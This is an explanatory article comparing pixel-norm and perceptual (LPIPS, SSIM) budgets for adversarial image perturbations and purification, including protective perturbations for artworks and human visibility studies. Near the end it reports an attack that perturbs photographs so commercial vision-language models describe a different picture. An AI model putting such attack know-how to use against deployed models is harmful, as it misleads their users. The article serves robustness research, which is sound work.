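# Perceptual and norm-based limits on adversarial image perturbations and purification

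## What are adversarial perturbations, purification and distance budgets?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. In images the change is usually small. An attacker shifts a photograph's colour values by amounts that a person hardly notices, and an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to a category) puts the photograph in the wrong category. The usual worry is that an attack will make a street-sign recogniser miss a stop sign, for example, or a face-recognition system fail to identify someone. More recently, artists and other owners of pictures have begun to use perturbations to stop image generators from editing or imitating their work. Purification means processing an image to remove a perturbation before a model uses the image.

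Researchers have to define how small an adversarial perturbation must be, because otherwise an attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat and count the new label as the model's error. They do this by setting a budget, which consists of a way to measure the distance between two images and the largest distance allowed. A norm budget limits the pixel differences, while a perceptual budget limits a distance designed to follow human judgement.

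### The attack problem

Take a clean image *x* with correct label *y*, and a classifier *f*. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the right answer. The attacker looks for the image *x′* that makes the loss as large as possible while staying within distance ε of the clean image:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

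Here *d* is the chosen distance and ε is the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) stated the problem using a general set of allowed perturbations instead of a particular distance. They then made it part of a larger problem, choosing the model's parameters so that this worst-case loss is small on average. Adversarial training attempts to solve the larger problem in practice by training a model on perturbed images generated against it during training. They wanted the allowed set to capture perceptual similarity, but they used a simple norm budget and suggested fuller notions of similarity as a direction for later research.

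*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) defines an attack as successful when the classifier labels *x* correctly, labels *x′* differently, and the distance between *x* and *x′* is at most ε. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020), a normally trained classifier scored 94.8% on clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten categories, and 0.0% under attack with a common norm budget.

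A robust accuracy figure means little without its threat model, which defines the changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. The budget sets only the allowed changes, not whether the attacker knows the model's parameters or the defence in front of the model.

### Norm budgets

To a computer an image is a list of numbers. A 32×32 colour photograph has three colour values per pixel, so 3,072 in all. For two images with *n* values each, the L-p distance is

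$$\|x - x'\|_p = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - x'_i|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1 this adds up the sizes of all the changes. With *p* = 2 it is the ordinary Euclidean distance. As *p* grows without limit the largest single change comes to dominate, and L-infinity is exactly that largest change. L0 is a convention more than a case of the formula, which breaks down at *p* = 0: it counts how many values have changed at all. (Some authors count pixels and others count colour values. Sharif and colleagues describe L0 as a number of pixels, but the maximum they give for a 32×32 image is 3,072.)

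A patch of four grey pixels shows how the measures differ. The table gives two possible perturbations of the patch, with brightness measured from 0 to 255.

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +8, −8, +4, 0 | 3 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| +12, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The L2 value in the top row is the square root of 64 + 64 + 16, which is 12. The two perturbations are equally large in L2. An L-infinity budget of 8 allows only the spread-out change, while an L0 budget of one pixel allows only the concentrated one.

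The most common budget in this literature is 8/255 in L-infinity. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each value change by up to 8 of the original levels, so a value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. Every value in the image may change by the full 8 levels at once.

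An L2 budget limits the combined change across all the colour values in an image. Laidlaw and colleagues set an L2 budget of 1 beside the L-infinity budget of 8/255 in their CIFAR-10 tests. An attacker can use that 1 to move a single colour value all the way from 0 to 255, or spread it evenly over all 3,072 values, which moves each by about 4.6 levels. Neither budget contains the other. The single-value change exceeds the L-infinity budget, while moving every value by 8 levels, which the L-infinity budget allows, gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. An L2 figure also has no clear meaning without the image's resolution, because the same budget of 1 spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image moves each value by less than one level.

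### SSIM

The Structural Similarity Index (SSIM), which dates from 2004, is a hand-designed formula that uses no trained neural network. It compares small windows taken from the same place in two images. For each pair of windows, it separately compares average brightness, contrast (how widely the pixel values spread around that average) and structure. The structure comparison removes differences in brightness and contrast, then checks whether the remaining pattern of light and dark rises and falls together in the two windows. SSIM multiplies the three results for each pair and averages the products over the image.

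SSIM scores run from −1 to 1, and identical images score 1. Because SSIM measures similarity rather than distance, an SSIM budget sets a minimum score, such as 0.95, whereas a norm budget sets a maximum distance.

### LPIPS, step by step

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). Despite its name, LPIPS is a distance, so a higher score means that the images are more different, according to the documentation for its Python package on PyPI. It compares the internal activations that a neural network, called the backbone, produces for each image, rather than the pixels. Zhang and colleagues tried three image classifiers as the backbone: AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet.

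The calculation runs as follows.

1. Pass both images through the backbone and keep the activations of several layers. Each layer gives a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at every position. Each place in that list is a channel, and responds to some visual feature.
2. At every position, scale the list of channel values so that its length (its L2 norm) is one. Only the mix of features counts after this, and their overall strength drops out.
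3. Subtract one image's scaled activations from the other's.
4. Multiply each channel's difference by that channel's weight.
5. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
6. Average over all positions in the layer.
7. Sum over the layers.

In symbols, with ŷ for the scaled activations, *w* for the weights, and *H* and *W* for the height and width of layer *l*:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot (\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}'^{\,l}_{hw}) \right\|_2^2$$

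The symbol ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication. *E-LPIPS* (2019), which builds a variant of the metric, gives the same formula.

The simplest example of LPIPS uses one layer, one position and two channels. Suppose the clean image gives activations (3, 4) and the perturbed image gives (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so scaling them to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2. With both weights set to one, the LPIPS score is the sum of their squares, 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The score would be the same if the perturbed image gave (40, 30), because scaling would still produce (0.8, 0.6).

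The word "learned" in the name refers to the weights. Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64×64-pixel patch with two distorted copies and asked which copy was closer to the original. In the simplest version of the metric, they kept the backbone fixed and adjusted only the channel weights (1,472 for VGG) so that the distances predicted people's choices as well as possible.

### Two versions of LPIPS

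Laidlaw and colleagues use a different formula under the same name. They scale the activations across channels as in step 2, divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, and string all the layers together into one long vector φ(*x*). The distance is then the plain L2 norm of the difference:

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

This version has no learned weights, and its final value is not squared. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the weights because Zhang and colleagues had found that the distance matches human vision well without them, and because an unweighted metric doesn't require collecting human judgements.

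*Proxies for Distortion and Consistency with Applications for Real-World Image Restoration* (2025) shows in an appendix that the original LPIPS is the square of an L2 distance between long vectors that include the weights. So if every weight equals one, the original score is exactly the square of Laidlaw and colleagues' score. For the pair of images in the two-channel example, the original score is 0.08 and the unsquared score is about 0.28.

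For the same reason, a budget set for one version cannot be used unchanged in the other. Laidlaw and colleagues allow a distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to 0.25 in the original version with equal weights. A budget of 0.05 in the original version corresponds to about 0.22 in theirs. On their scale, the first budget is therefore a little over twice the second, although 0.5 is ten times 0.05. The conversion is only a guide because the original has learned weights that differ from one, and two papers may use different backbones.

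In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) write LPIPS in its squared, weighted form, but they take from Laidlaw and colleagues the rule that people can see a difference once the distance exceeds 0.5. If their code follows their formula, their 0.5 corresponds to roughly 0.71 on the unsquared scale where the rule originated, assuming equal weights.

### Purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, define adversarial purification as a class of defences that remove perturbations with a generative model, meaning a model that can produce realistic images. Simpler processing can also remove perturbations; an old example is JPEG compression, which discards detail that is rare in natural scenes. Because a purifier processes images before they reach an existing classifier, nobody has to retrain the classifier or guess in advance which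 attack will come. Many purifiers now use a diffusion model, a generative model trained by adding random noise to images step by step and learning to remove it. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) and DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, both use that ability to turn a perturbed image back into something like a clean one. Purification involves three images: the clean image, the perturbed image (the clean one plus the perturbation) and the purified image that the purifier produces. The defender receives only the perturbed image, so they cannot compare the purified image with the clean one.

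### Protective perturbations

A protective perturbation is one that an image's owner adds to stop generative models from editing or imitating the image. Artists use the tool Glaze, for instance, to alter their pictures slightly, within an LPIPS budget, before posting them (*Glaze*, 2023). The owner computes the perturbation as an attacker would, but with a different loss. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, in which the owner searches within the budget for an image that the editing model encodes almost as if it were plain grey. Here the usual moral roles are reversed, with the owner making the perturbation and an unauthorised editor purifying it. Kim and colleagues point out that this puts the owner at a disadvantage, because the perturbation cannot adapt to purifiers that appear after the picture is public. The owner may not know the editing model either. In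 *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), the owner prepares the perturbation against a stand-in model, and the editor can purify the picture and then edit it with a different model.

| Who | Clean image | Perturbed image | Purified image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker of a classifier | Has it | Makes it | Can compute it only with access to the purifier |
| Defender of a classifier | Never sees it | Receives it | Makes it |
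| Owner protecting a picture | Has it | Makes it and publishes it | Normally never sees it |
| Unauthorised editor | Never sees it | Downloads it | Makes it |
| Researcher running a test | Has it | Has it | Has it |

An attacker in the top row who does know the defence, and designs the attack around it, is making an adaptive attack.

Whoever purifies an image lacks the clean version, so any budget on purification has to start from the perturbed one. Kim and colleagues model the purifier as someone who searches for the most natural-looking image within ε of the perturbed image. The clean image always lies inside that search area, since the owner moved at most ε away from it. But the purifier may move in the wrong direction. With a norm or the unsquared LPIPS, the purified image can then end up as far as 2ε from the clean one, so two steps of 16/255 in L-infinity can add up to 32/255. With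 the original, squared LPIPS, the limit is 4ε, so two steps that each respect a budget of 0.05 can leave the purified image at a distance of 0.20 from the clean one.

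## Why do the two kinds of budget allow different changes?

A norm budget limits only the size of the pixel changes. An LPIPS budget limits how much those changes alter the backbone's activations, which also depends on the direction of the change and the original image. The two budgets therefore allow differently shaped regions around the same photograph, so an altered image can meet one budget and exceed the other.

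### Norm budgets: one shape for every image

An image with *n* colour values is a point in a space of *n* dimensions. The images within an L2 budget of ε form a ball around the clean image, and the images within an L-infinity budget form a cube with sides 2ε long. Around a different photograph the ball or cube has the same shape and size. (The only exception comes at the ends of the colour range. A black pixel cannot get darker, so part of the region is cut off.)

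*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) describes norm budgets as isotropic and global, meaning that the measured size of a perturbation depends on neither its direction nor the image it is applied to. Strictly, "isotropic" fits only L2. An L-infinity budget forms a cube, whose corners are much further from the original image than the centres of its faces. With a budget of 8/255 on a 32×32 colour image, the centre of a face is at an L2 distance of 0.031 from the original, while a corner is at 1.74, the maximum the budget allows.

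An L-p norm does not depend on where an image is changed. Shuffling a perturbation's values among the pixels, or reversing some of their signs, leaves every L-p norm the same. In the opinion piece *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) objects that this treats all pixels alike, although the ones that form edges matter more to a viewer.

For example, a row of eight grey pixels from a striped pattern might have brightness 100, 100, 140, 140, 100, 100, 140, 140, with the stripes continuing past both ends. The blur in the table replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's.

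| Change | New values | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by 8 | 108, 108, 148, 148, 108, 108, 148, 148 | 8 | 22.6 |
| Add 8 and subtract 8 in turn | 108, 92, 148, 132, 108, 92, 148, 132 | 8 | 22.6 |
| Blur | 110, 110, 130, 130, 110, 110, 130, 130 | 10 | 28.3 |
| Shift the stripes by one pixel | 140, 100, 100, 140, 140, 100, 100, 140 | 40 | 80 |

Brightening the row keeps the stripes intact and barely changes how they look, while adding alternating noise lays a new pattern over them. The two changes have identical norms, and the brightening is five times as large as an L-infinity budget of 8 levels allows.

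### LPIPS budgets: an ellipsoid that depends on the image

The geometry is easiest to see in the unsquared form of LPIPS, where the distance is the L2 norm of φ(*x* + δ) − φ(*x*). Here δ is the perturbation and φ(*x*) is the long vector of scaled activations. When δ is small, the activations change roughly in proportion to it:

$$\phi(x + \delta) \approx \phi(x) + J\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d(x, x + \delta) \approx \|J\delta\|_2$$

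*J* is the Jacobian of φ at *x*, a matrix with one row for every activation and one column for every colour value. Each entry gives the rate at which one activation changes as one colour value changes. The budget then allows every δ for which the length of *J*δ is at most ε, and those perturbations fill an ellipsoid. It is short in directions that change the activations quickly and long in directions that hardly change them. (The original, squared LPIPS gives ellipsoids too, with the learned weights multiplied into *J* and √ε in place of ε.)

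Suppose an image has only two values, and that

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With a budget of 1, a perturbation (*a*, *b*) must satisfy √(100*a*² + *b*²) ≤ 1. If only one value changes, the first can move by up to 0.1 and the second by up to 1.0, which is the whole range from black to white. Changing both values by (0.06, 0.8) also uses the entire budget.

No L2 ball matches this region. In two dimensions the ball is a disc, and a disc of radius 0.1 fits inside the ellipse but excludes most of the changes the ellipse allows in the second direction. A disc of radius 1 covers the ellipse but also includes (1, 0), for which *J*δ has length 10. A disc with the same area as the ellipse has a radius of about 0.316. It includes (0.3, 0), which is at three times the LPIPS budget, and excludes (0, 0.9), which is within the budget.

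At another image the Jacobian may be diag(1, 10). The ellipse then lies the other way, so the first value can move by 1.0 and the second by only 0.1. The L2 disc does not change. The Jacobian also depends on the backbone. Laidlaw and colleagues found that distances computed with AlexNet tend to be about twice those computed with ResNet-50, another image classifier, so they used a budget of 0.5 for AlexNet and 0.25 for ResNet-50.

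Vision scientists used this geometry before researchers applied it to adversarial robustness. *Derivatives and Inverse of Cascaded Linear+Nonlinear Neural Models* (2017) derives the same ellipsoid for models of the visual system, treating perceived difference as distance between a model's responses. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) uses the extreme axes of such ellipsoids to predict which distortions of an image people will find most and least visible. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) compares models by their local geometry.

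The ellipsoid is an approximation that gets worse as the perturbation grows. The true region under an LPIPS budget is not convex, as Laidlaw and colleagues note, so an equal blend of two permitted images may exceed the budget. Under an L2 or L-infinity budget, the blend is always permitted. The lack of convexity makes it harder to keep an attack inside an LPIPS budget.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

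Sharif and colleagues ask whether staying within a budget is necessary for an image to look like the original, and whether it is sufficient. It is necessary if every image that looks like the original is within the budget, and sufficient if every image within the budget looks like the original.

A budget that fails the first test excludes perturbations that an attacker could use, so adversarial training within it does not prepare a model for them. If the budget fails the second test, an attack may count as successful even though a person would also have changed the image's label. Adversarial training can then do harm by teaching the model to keep the old label on such images.

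Small shifts and rotations show that norm budgets are not necessary. Sharif and colleagues examined two 32×32 images from earlier work, a dog that a classifier labelled a cat after a slight shift and rotation, and a horse that it labelled a truck. To a person each looks much like its original, but the distances are enormous:

| Norm | Distance after the shift and rotation | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|
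| L0 | at least 3,010 | 3,072 |
| L2 | at least 15.83 | 55.43 |
| L-infinity | at least 0.87 | 1 |

The L-infinity distance is about 28 times the common budget of 8/255. The L2 distance is about nine times 1.74, the maximum L2 distance that the same budget allows.

A larger budget would not solve the problem. Moving all 3,072 values by about 73 levels each gives an L2 norm of 15.83. The L2 distance from a 32×32 photograph to a plain grey square of the same average value is 55.43 times the standard deviation of the photograph's values. A budget of 15.83 would therefore let an attacker replace most photographs with a grey square, because their standard deviation is below 0.29 with values scaled from 0 to 1.

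The same problem appears in an example from Muthukumar and colleagues, who perturbed a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L-infinity norm of 240/255. Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change of saturation left the rose hip recognisable, but the fourth perturbation turned the photograph into a picture of something else. Because the norms are equal, any L-infinity budget allows either all four changes or none. This norm is far larger than the budgets normally used, so the example doesn't show that those budgets admit mislabelled images. However, Sharif and colleagues found in user studies that people misread some images within budgets from earlier work.

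Muthukumar and colleagues propose a different measure, projected displacement. For each image, they collect the directions that lead towards training images with other labels and measure how far a perturbation moves along the worst of them. Like an LPIPS budget, a budget on this measure depends on direction and on the starting image, but the region it allows is convex. The measure needs labelled training data but no pretrained network, and it measures the risk to the label rather than the visibility of the change.

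Combining several measures doesn't automatically help either. A rule that requires an image to satisfy both an L2 budget and an SSIM budget still rejects the rotated horse, because the L2 budget does. A rule that accepts an image satisfying either budget still admits every misleading image that the L2 budget admits. Sharif and colleagues make this point in general terms. SSIM also has both faults on its own. It gives the rotated horse only 0.36 out of 1, but 0.89 to a pair of pictures showing different animals.

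LPIPS has to pass the same two tests. Its formula doesn't guarantee that it will, so researchers have to measure whether its ellipsoids are long in the directions that people fail to notice.

### Distances across kinds of attack

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the L-p and LPIPS distances between clean and perturbed images for five attacks on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. Two of the attacks were ordinary L-infinity and L2 attacks. The other three perturbed the image in its JPEG-compressed form, bent it by moving pixels slightly, or recoloured it.

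Across the five attacks, the L-p distances varied widely, while the LPIPS distances were similar. A norm budget would have to be very large to cover all five, and the researchers expected a model trained with it to perform poorly. One moderate LPIPS budget can cover them all.

However, changes with similar LPIPS distances were not equally visible. People noticed the recolouring more often than any of the other four attacks at every strength tested. At medium strength, they noticed it in 42% of image pairs, compared with 11% to 17% for the others. If LPIPS followed visibility closely, the recoloured images should have been further from their originals.

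### Texture

Noise of a given size has the same norm in a clear sky as in a patch of gravel. It should usually add less LPIPS distance in the gravel, because LPIPS scales the activations at each position to length one. At a position with two channels and activations (3, 4), raising the second channel by 1 moves the scaled activations by about 0.103. At a position with activations (30, 40), the same rise moves them by about 0.012, roughly a ninth as much. Textured areas tend to produce strong activations, so an LPIPS budget leaves more room for noise in them.

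A recent measurement supports this reasoning, but for a different distance. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, introduced a perceptual distance that compares an image model's early activations and counts only changes that strongly affect the model's output. In one photograph, this distance was 2.3 times as sensitive to faint patterns in the smoothest quarter of the image as in the most textured quarter. People also detect faint patterns less reliably against texture.

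Redrawing the gravel with different stones, however, counts as a change under LPIPS, even if the new stones look like the same kind of gravel, because LPIPS compares activations position by position. DISTS, another learned distance, is specifically designed to tolerate replaced texture.

### Colour, brightness and blur

A tint that moves every colour value by 15 levels has an L-infinity norm of 15/255, nearly twice the common budget of 8/255. In a 32×32 image its L2 norm is about 3.3, also well over the budget of 1 that Laidlaw and colleagues used. Blur changes values mainly at edges. The blur in the striped example moves the pixels beside an edge by a quarter of the edge's height, so the 8/255 budget permits it only where edges are no more than 32 levels high. An L2 budget limits the total change over the whole image, so it can permit visible blur in a photograph with few strong edges.

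Saini and colleagues measured how LPIPS responds to these changes on real photographs. They scaled two distortions to the same total squared pixel change, mixed them in varying amounts, and traced contours of mixtures at equal distance from the original. With squared pixel error, the contours were almost circles, as expected for an L2 ball. With LPIPS on a VGG backbone, the contours for one photograph were 1.61 times as long in the direction of a colour change as in the direction of blur. For a second photograph, they were 2.74 times as long in the direction of a uniform brightness change as in the direction of noise. Each ratio comes from a single photograph, so the values may not hold for others.

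An LPIPS budget therefore allows larger changes in colour and brightness than an L2 budget of comparable size, but less blur and noise. In this respect it is closer to human judgement. Saini and colleagues cite an example in which people rated a brightened image 4.4 on a quality scale from 1 to 5 and a blurred one 1.2, although both had the same pixel error.

Ordinary adversarial noise can also exceed an LPIPS budget while staying within a norm budget. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues generated images with L-infinity, L2, bending and recolouring attacks. The images' average LPIPS distance was 1.13 with an AlexNet backbone, more than twice the 0.5 they allowed in their perceptual attacks. The average covers all four attacks, so it doesn't show what share of the norm-bounded images would exceed 0.5, but a budget of 0.5 is not just a looser version of the usual norm budgets.

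### Displacement

Norm budgets work worst for shifts and rotations, and LPIPS helps less than one might expect. If a pattern moves far enough, it activates the backbone at a different grid position, and LPIPS measures a difference at both the old and new positions. Deeper layers have coarser grids, so small movements affect them less.

*An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) tested this by shifting 64×64 reference patches by a few pixels and checking how well each metric still predicted human judgements. When the task was to predict which of two distorted copies people thought closer to the original, a two-pixel shift lowered the score of a multi-scale version of SSIM by more than 7 percentage points and left the LPIPS score almost unchanged. When the task was to predict whether people would see any difference, the SSIM variant's score fell by about 18 points.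 The LPIPS score fell by about 7 points without its learned weights and 3 with them.

LPIPS does worse on a stricter test. In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) measured the smallest shifts and rotations that people can reliably see in natural photographs. They then used human quality ratings to put each metric on a common scale, and found how far an image had to be shifted or rotated before the metric's score reached the level of a just-visible distortion. The figures below are for ImageNet photographs. Shifts are in degrees of visual angle, and root-mean-square error is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of values.

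| | Shift | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.23° | 3.6° |
| LPIPS | 0.05° | 0.15° |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.036° | 0.19° |

By this measure, LPIPS is far stricter than people and about as strict as an L2 norm. Its threshold for rotation is slightly lower than the norm's, but the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap. Part of the measured distance may come from the rotation procedure, since turning a digital image by a fraction of a degree means recalculating its pixels, which can blur it a little.

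These thresholds don't necessarily conflict with the similar LPIPS distances that Laidlaw and colleagues found for their bending attack. That attack moves parts of an image by small amounts, whereas a rotation of 3.6° moves the corners of a 224×224 image by about ten pixels. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also compared how strongly each metric responds to different changes per unit of pixel error. On the ImageNet photographs, LPIPS responded more to a yellow-blue change in the lighting than to a shift or a change of scale, while people responded less to the lighting change than to either of the others. A shift therefore uses less of an LPIPS budget than a yellow-blue lighting change with the same L2 norm, but even a slight shift can have such a large L2 norm that it still exceeds the budget.

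## How well does each distance match what people see?

Researchers have asked people whether they notice a change in perturbed images and what the images show. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. A yellow tint over a photograph of a dog is easy to see, but the photograph still shows a dog. A few pen strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, and someone who never saw the 3 has no reason to suspect a change. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to avoid changes that people see. Measuring robustness only requires that the picture keep showing the same thing, because the score counts the original label as correct for every image within the budget.

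### Noticing a change

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how visible perturbations are under norm and LPIPS budgets. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a photograph from ImageNet-100 and a perturbed copy, in random order. Each image appeared for one second, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the worker then said whether they were the same or different. The study covered seven attacks at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the two images were identical, people still answered "different" 4.1% of the time, so a rate near 4% for a perturbed pair means the change is practically invisible.

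The table shows how often people answered "different" for four of the attacks. PPGD and LPA both search for a damaging image within an LPIPS budget, measured here with unsquared LPIPS and an AlexNet backbone. The L2 budgets look large compared with the budget of 1 for CIFAR-10 because these photographs have many more pixels.

| Attack | Budgets | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
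| L-infinity | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 2.4, 4.7, 9.4 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| PPGD | 0.25, 0.5, 1 in LPIPS | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA | 0.25, 0.5, 1 in LPIPS | 14% | 27% | 45% |

People noticed 39% of perturbations at the common budget of 8/255 and 11% at half that budget. With an LPIPS budget of 0.5, they noticed 9% of the PPGD images and 27% of the LPA images. If LPIPS measured visibility exactly, two attacks that used the same budget in full would be equally visible. However, PPGD may have left more of its budget unused, which would explain part of the difference.

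The LPA figures also rise gradually, from 14% to 27% to 45%. They give little support to the rule R-LPIPS adopted, that people can see a difference once the distance exceeds 0.5. Some people noticed changes at a distance of 0.25, and more than half of the answers at a distance of 1 were still "same". Laidlaw and colleagues generated each perturbation against a classifier trained to resist that attack, so the percentages may differ for perturbations made against ordinary classifiers.

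### The 0.94 correlation

For each attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of image pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet as the backbone, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and almost as high with ResNet-50. L2 distance did worse than LPIPS with any trained backbone they mention, and also worse than LPIPS with an untrained network with random weights. Some of LPIPS's advantage over L2 therefore seems to come from how the network combines neighbouring pixels, even before training.

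The correlation is calculated from 21 averages, one for each combination of attack and strength, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the change in a particular image. If three attacks have average distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and people notice the change in 10%, 30% and 50% of their images, the correlation between the average distances and those percentages is exactly 1. It would still be 1 if the distances for the strongest attack ranged from 0.5 to 1.1 and people were just as likely to notice the change at 0.5 as at 1.1. LPIPS would then be useless for predicting which of that attack's changes people notice.

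The 0.94 is good evidence for using LPIPS to compare whole attacks, but weaker evidence that a fixed LPIPS limit will exclude images with visible changes and admit those without, because a budget applies to one image at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues used the visibility figures themselves to choose comparable budgets for different attacks.

### Different visibility under the same norm budget

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two smaller studies with a more recent attack, M-Attack-V2. The attack perturbs a photograph so that a commercial model that answers questions about images describes a different picture. Participants saw 50 images, half perturbed, and labelled each "perturbed" or "clean". Unlike the workers in the earlier study, they did not see the originals.

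| L-infinity budget | Perturbed images flagged | Clean images flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% |

Even at twice the common budget, people looking for perturbations judged more than half of the perturbed images to be clean. The attack works with a smaller budget against some models. At 8/255, it succeeded on 98% of the images tested against Grok 4.7, a current commercial model.

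The 27.4% is lower than the 39% that Laidlaw and colleagues found at the same budget. Having no original to compare with probably made the task harder, but the attacks, photographs and instructions also differed, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to the missing original.

In the other study, ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. Zhao and colleagues told them that exactly half of the images were perturbed, although all 40 were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. The percentages of images picked from each attack therefore had to average 50%, however visible the perturbations were. These percentages rank the attacks by visibility but are not detection rates.

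The last column below gives the average change each attack made per colour value in the main experiments, converted to a scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack | Images picked as perturbed | Average change per value |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 13.8 levels |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.0 levels |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 9.7 levels |
| M-Attack | 30% | 7.7 levels |

The average change, which is the L1 norm divided by the number of values, explains some of the ranking because people picked the two attacks with the larger averages more often. But SSA-CWA has a larger average change than AnyAttack and a slightly larger L2 norm, yet people picked AnyAttack most often, by 30 percentage points. The pattern of the noise must matter as well as its amount, although a study of ten people can't show which features of the pattern made AnyAttack easier to notice.

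### Ratings of individual images

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, avoided the problem with averages by comparing distances with human ratings image by image. They applied six attacks, at five strengths each, to twelve ImageNet photographs, which gave 360 perturbed images. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people saw each perturbed image beside its original and rated the damage on a five-point scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible".

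The researchers then tested three norms and fifteen image fidelity formulas, none of which was a learned distance such as LPIPS. The rank correlations below show how closely each measure's ranking of the images matched the ranking from the ratings.

| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion (MAD) | 0.973 |
| L2 | 0.958 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 0.958 |
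| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L0 | 0.915 |
| L-infinity | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues concluded that L-p norms are unsuitable for measuring visible perturbations. Their L-infinity result supports this, but their L2 result does not. Of the fifteen formulas, only MAD, a hand-designed measure from 2010, ordered the images better than L2 did. SSIM did slightly worse than L2.

They based their conclusion partly on the ordinary correlation after fitting a curve to the scores, which is 0.914 for L2 and 0.962 for PSNR. PSNR is just the L2 distance on a logarithmic scale, reversed so that higher means better. For images of the same size, the two always give the same order, so their rank correlations are identical. The gap in the ordinary correlation comes from how well the fitted curve suits each scale, and PSNR contains no extra information about human vision. The rank correlation is more relevant here because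 a budget only sets a cutoff in that order.

L2 probably did so well because the test suited it. All six attacks added noise that follows the gradient of the classifier's loss, at strengths from imperceptible to severe. None of them shifted, rotated or recoloured an image, and those are the changes on which L2 disagrees most with people. In Laidlaw and colleagues' test, which included bending and recolouring, L2 fell behind LPIPS. If an attacker can only add noise, L2 may predict visibility nearly as well as more elaborate measures.

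Even for noise, L-infinity distance doesn't reliably match what people see. When Laidlaw and colleagues raised the L-infinity budget for one attack, its perturbations became more visible, but the norm is a poor way to compare perturbations that spread their changes differently.

### Choosing the closer of two images

Most tests of learned distances use the task on which Zhang and colleagues tuned LPIPS, in which people choose which of two images looks more like a reference image. A distance agrees with them if it is smaller for the image they chose, so guessing would score 50%.

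In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) compared many distances on two collections of such choices. BAPPS contains the small distorted patches that Zhang and colleagues used. NIGHTS contains larger synthetic images that differ, for example, in pose, viewpoint, and the number and shape of objects.

Newer distances often use networks trained on many more images than AlexNet. CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, and DINO was trained on images without labels. DreamSim combines three such networks and adjusts them to fit the human choices in NIGHTS.

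| Distance | Agreement on NIGHTS | Agreement on BAPPS |
|---|---|---|
| R-LPIPS, trained on BAPPS | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 68.2% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 71.5% |
| CLIP after adversarial training | 92.3% | 74.1% |
| DreamSim, trained on NIGHTS | 96.2% | 73.1% |

The CLIP rows use the ConvNeXt-B network design, and other designs gave somewhat different scores. R-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS trained to resist attacks, so ordinary LPIPS may score differently.

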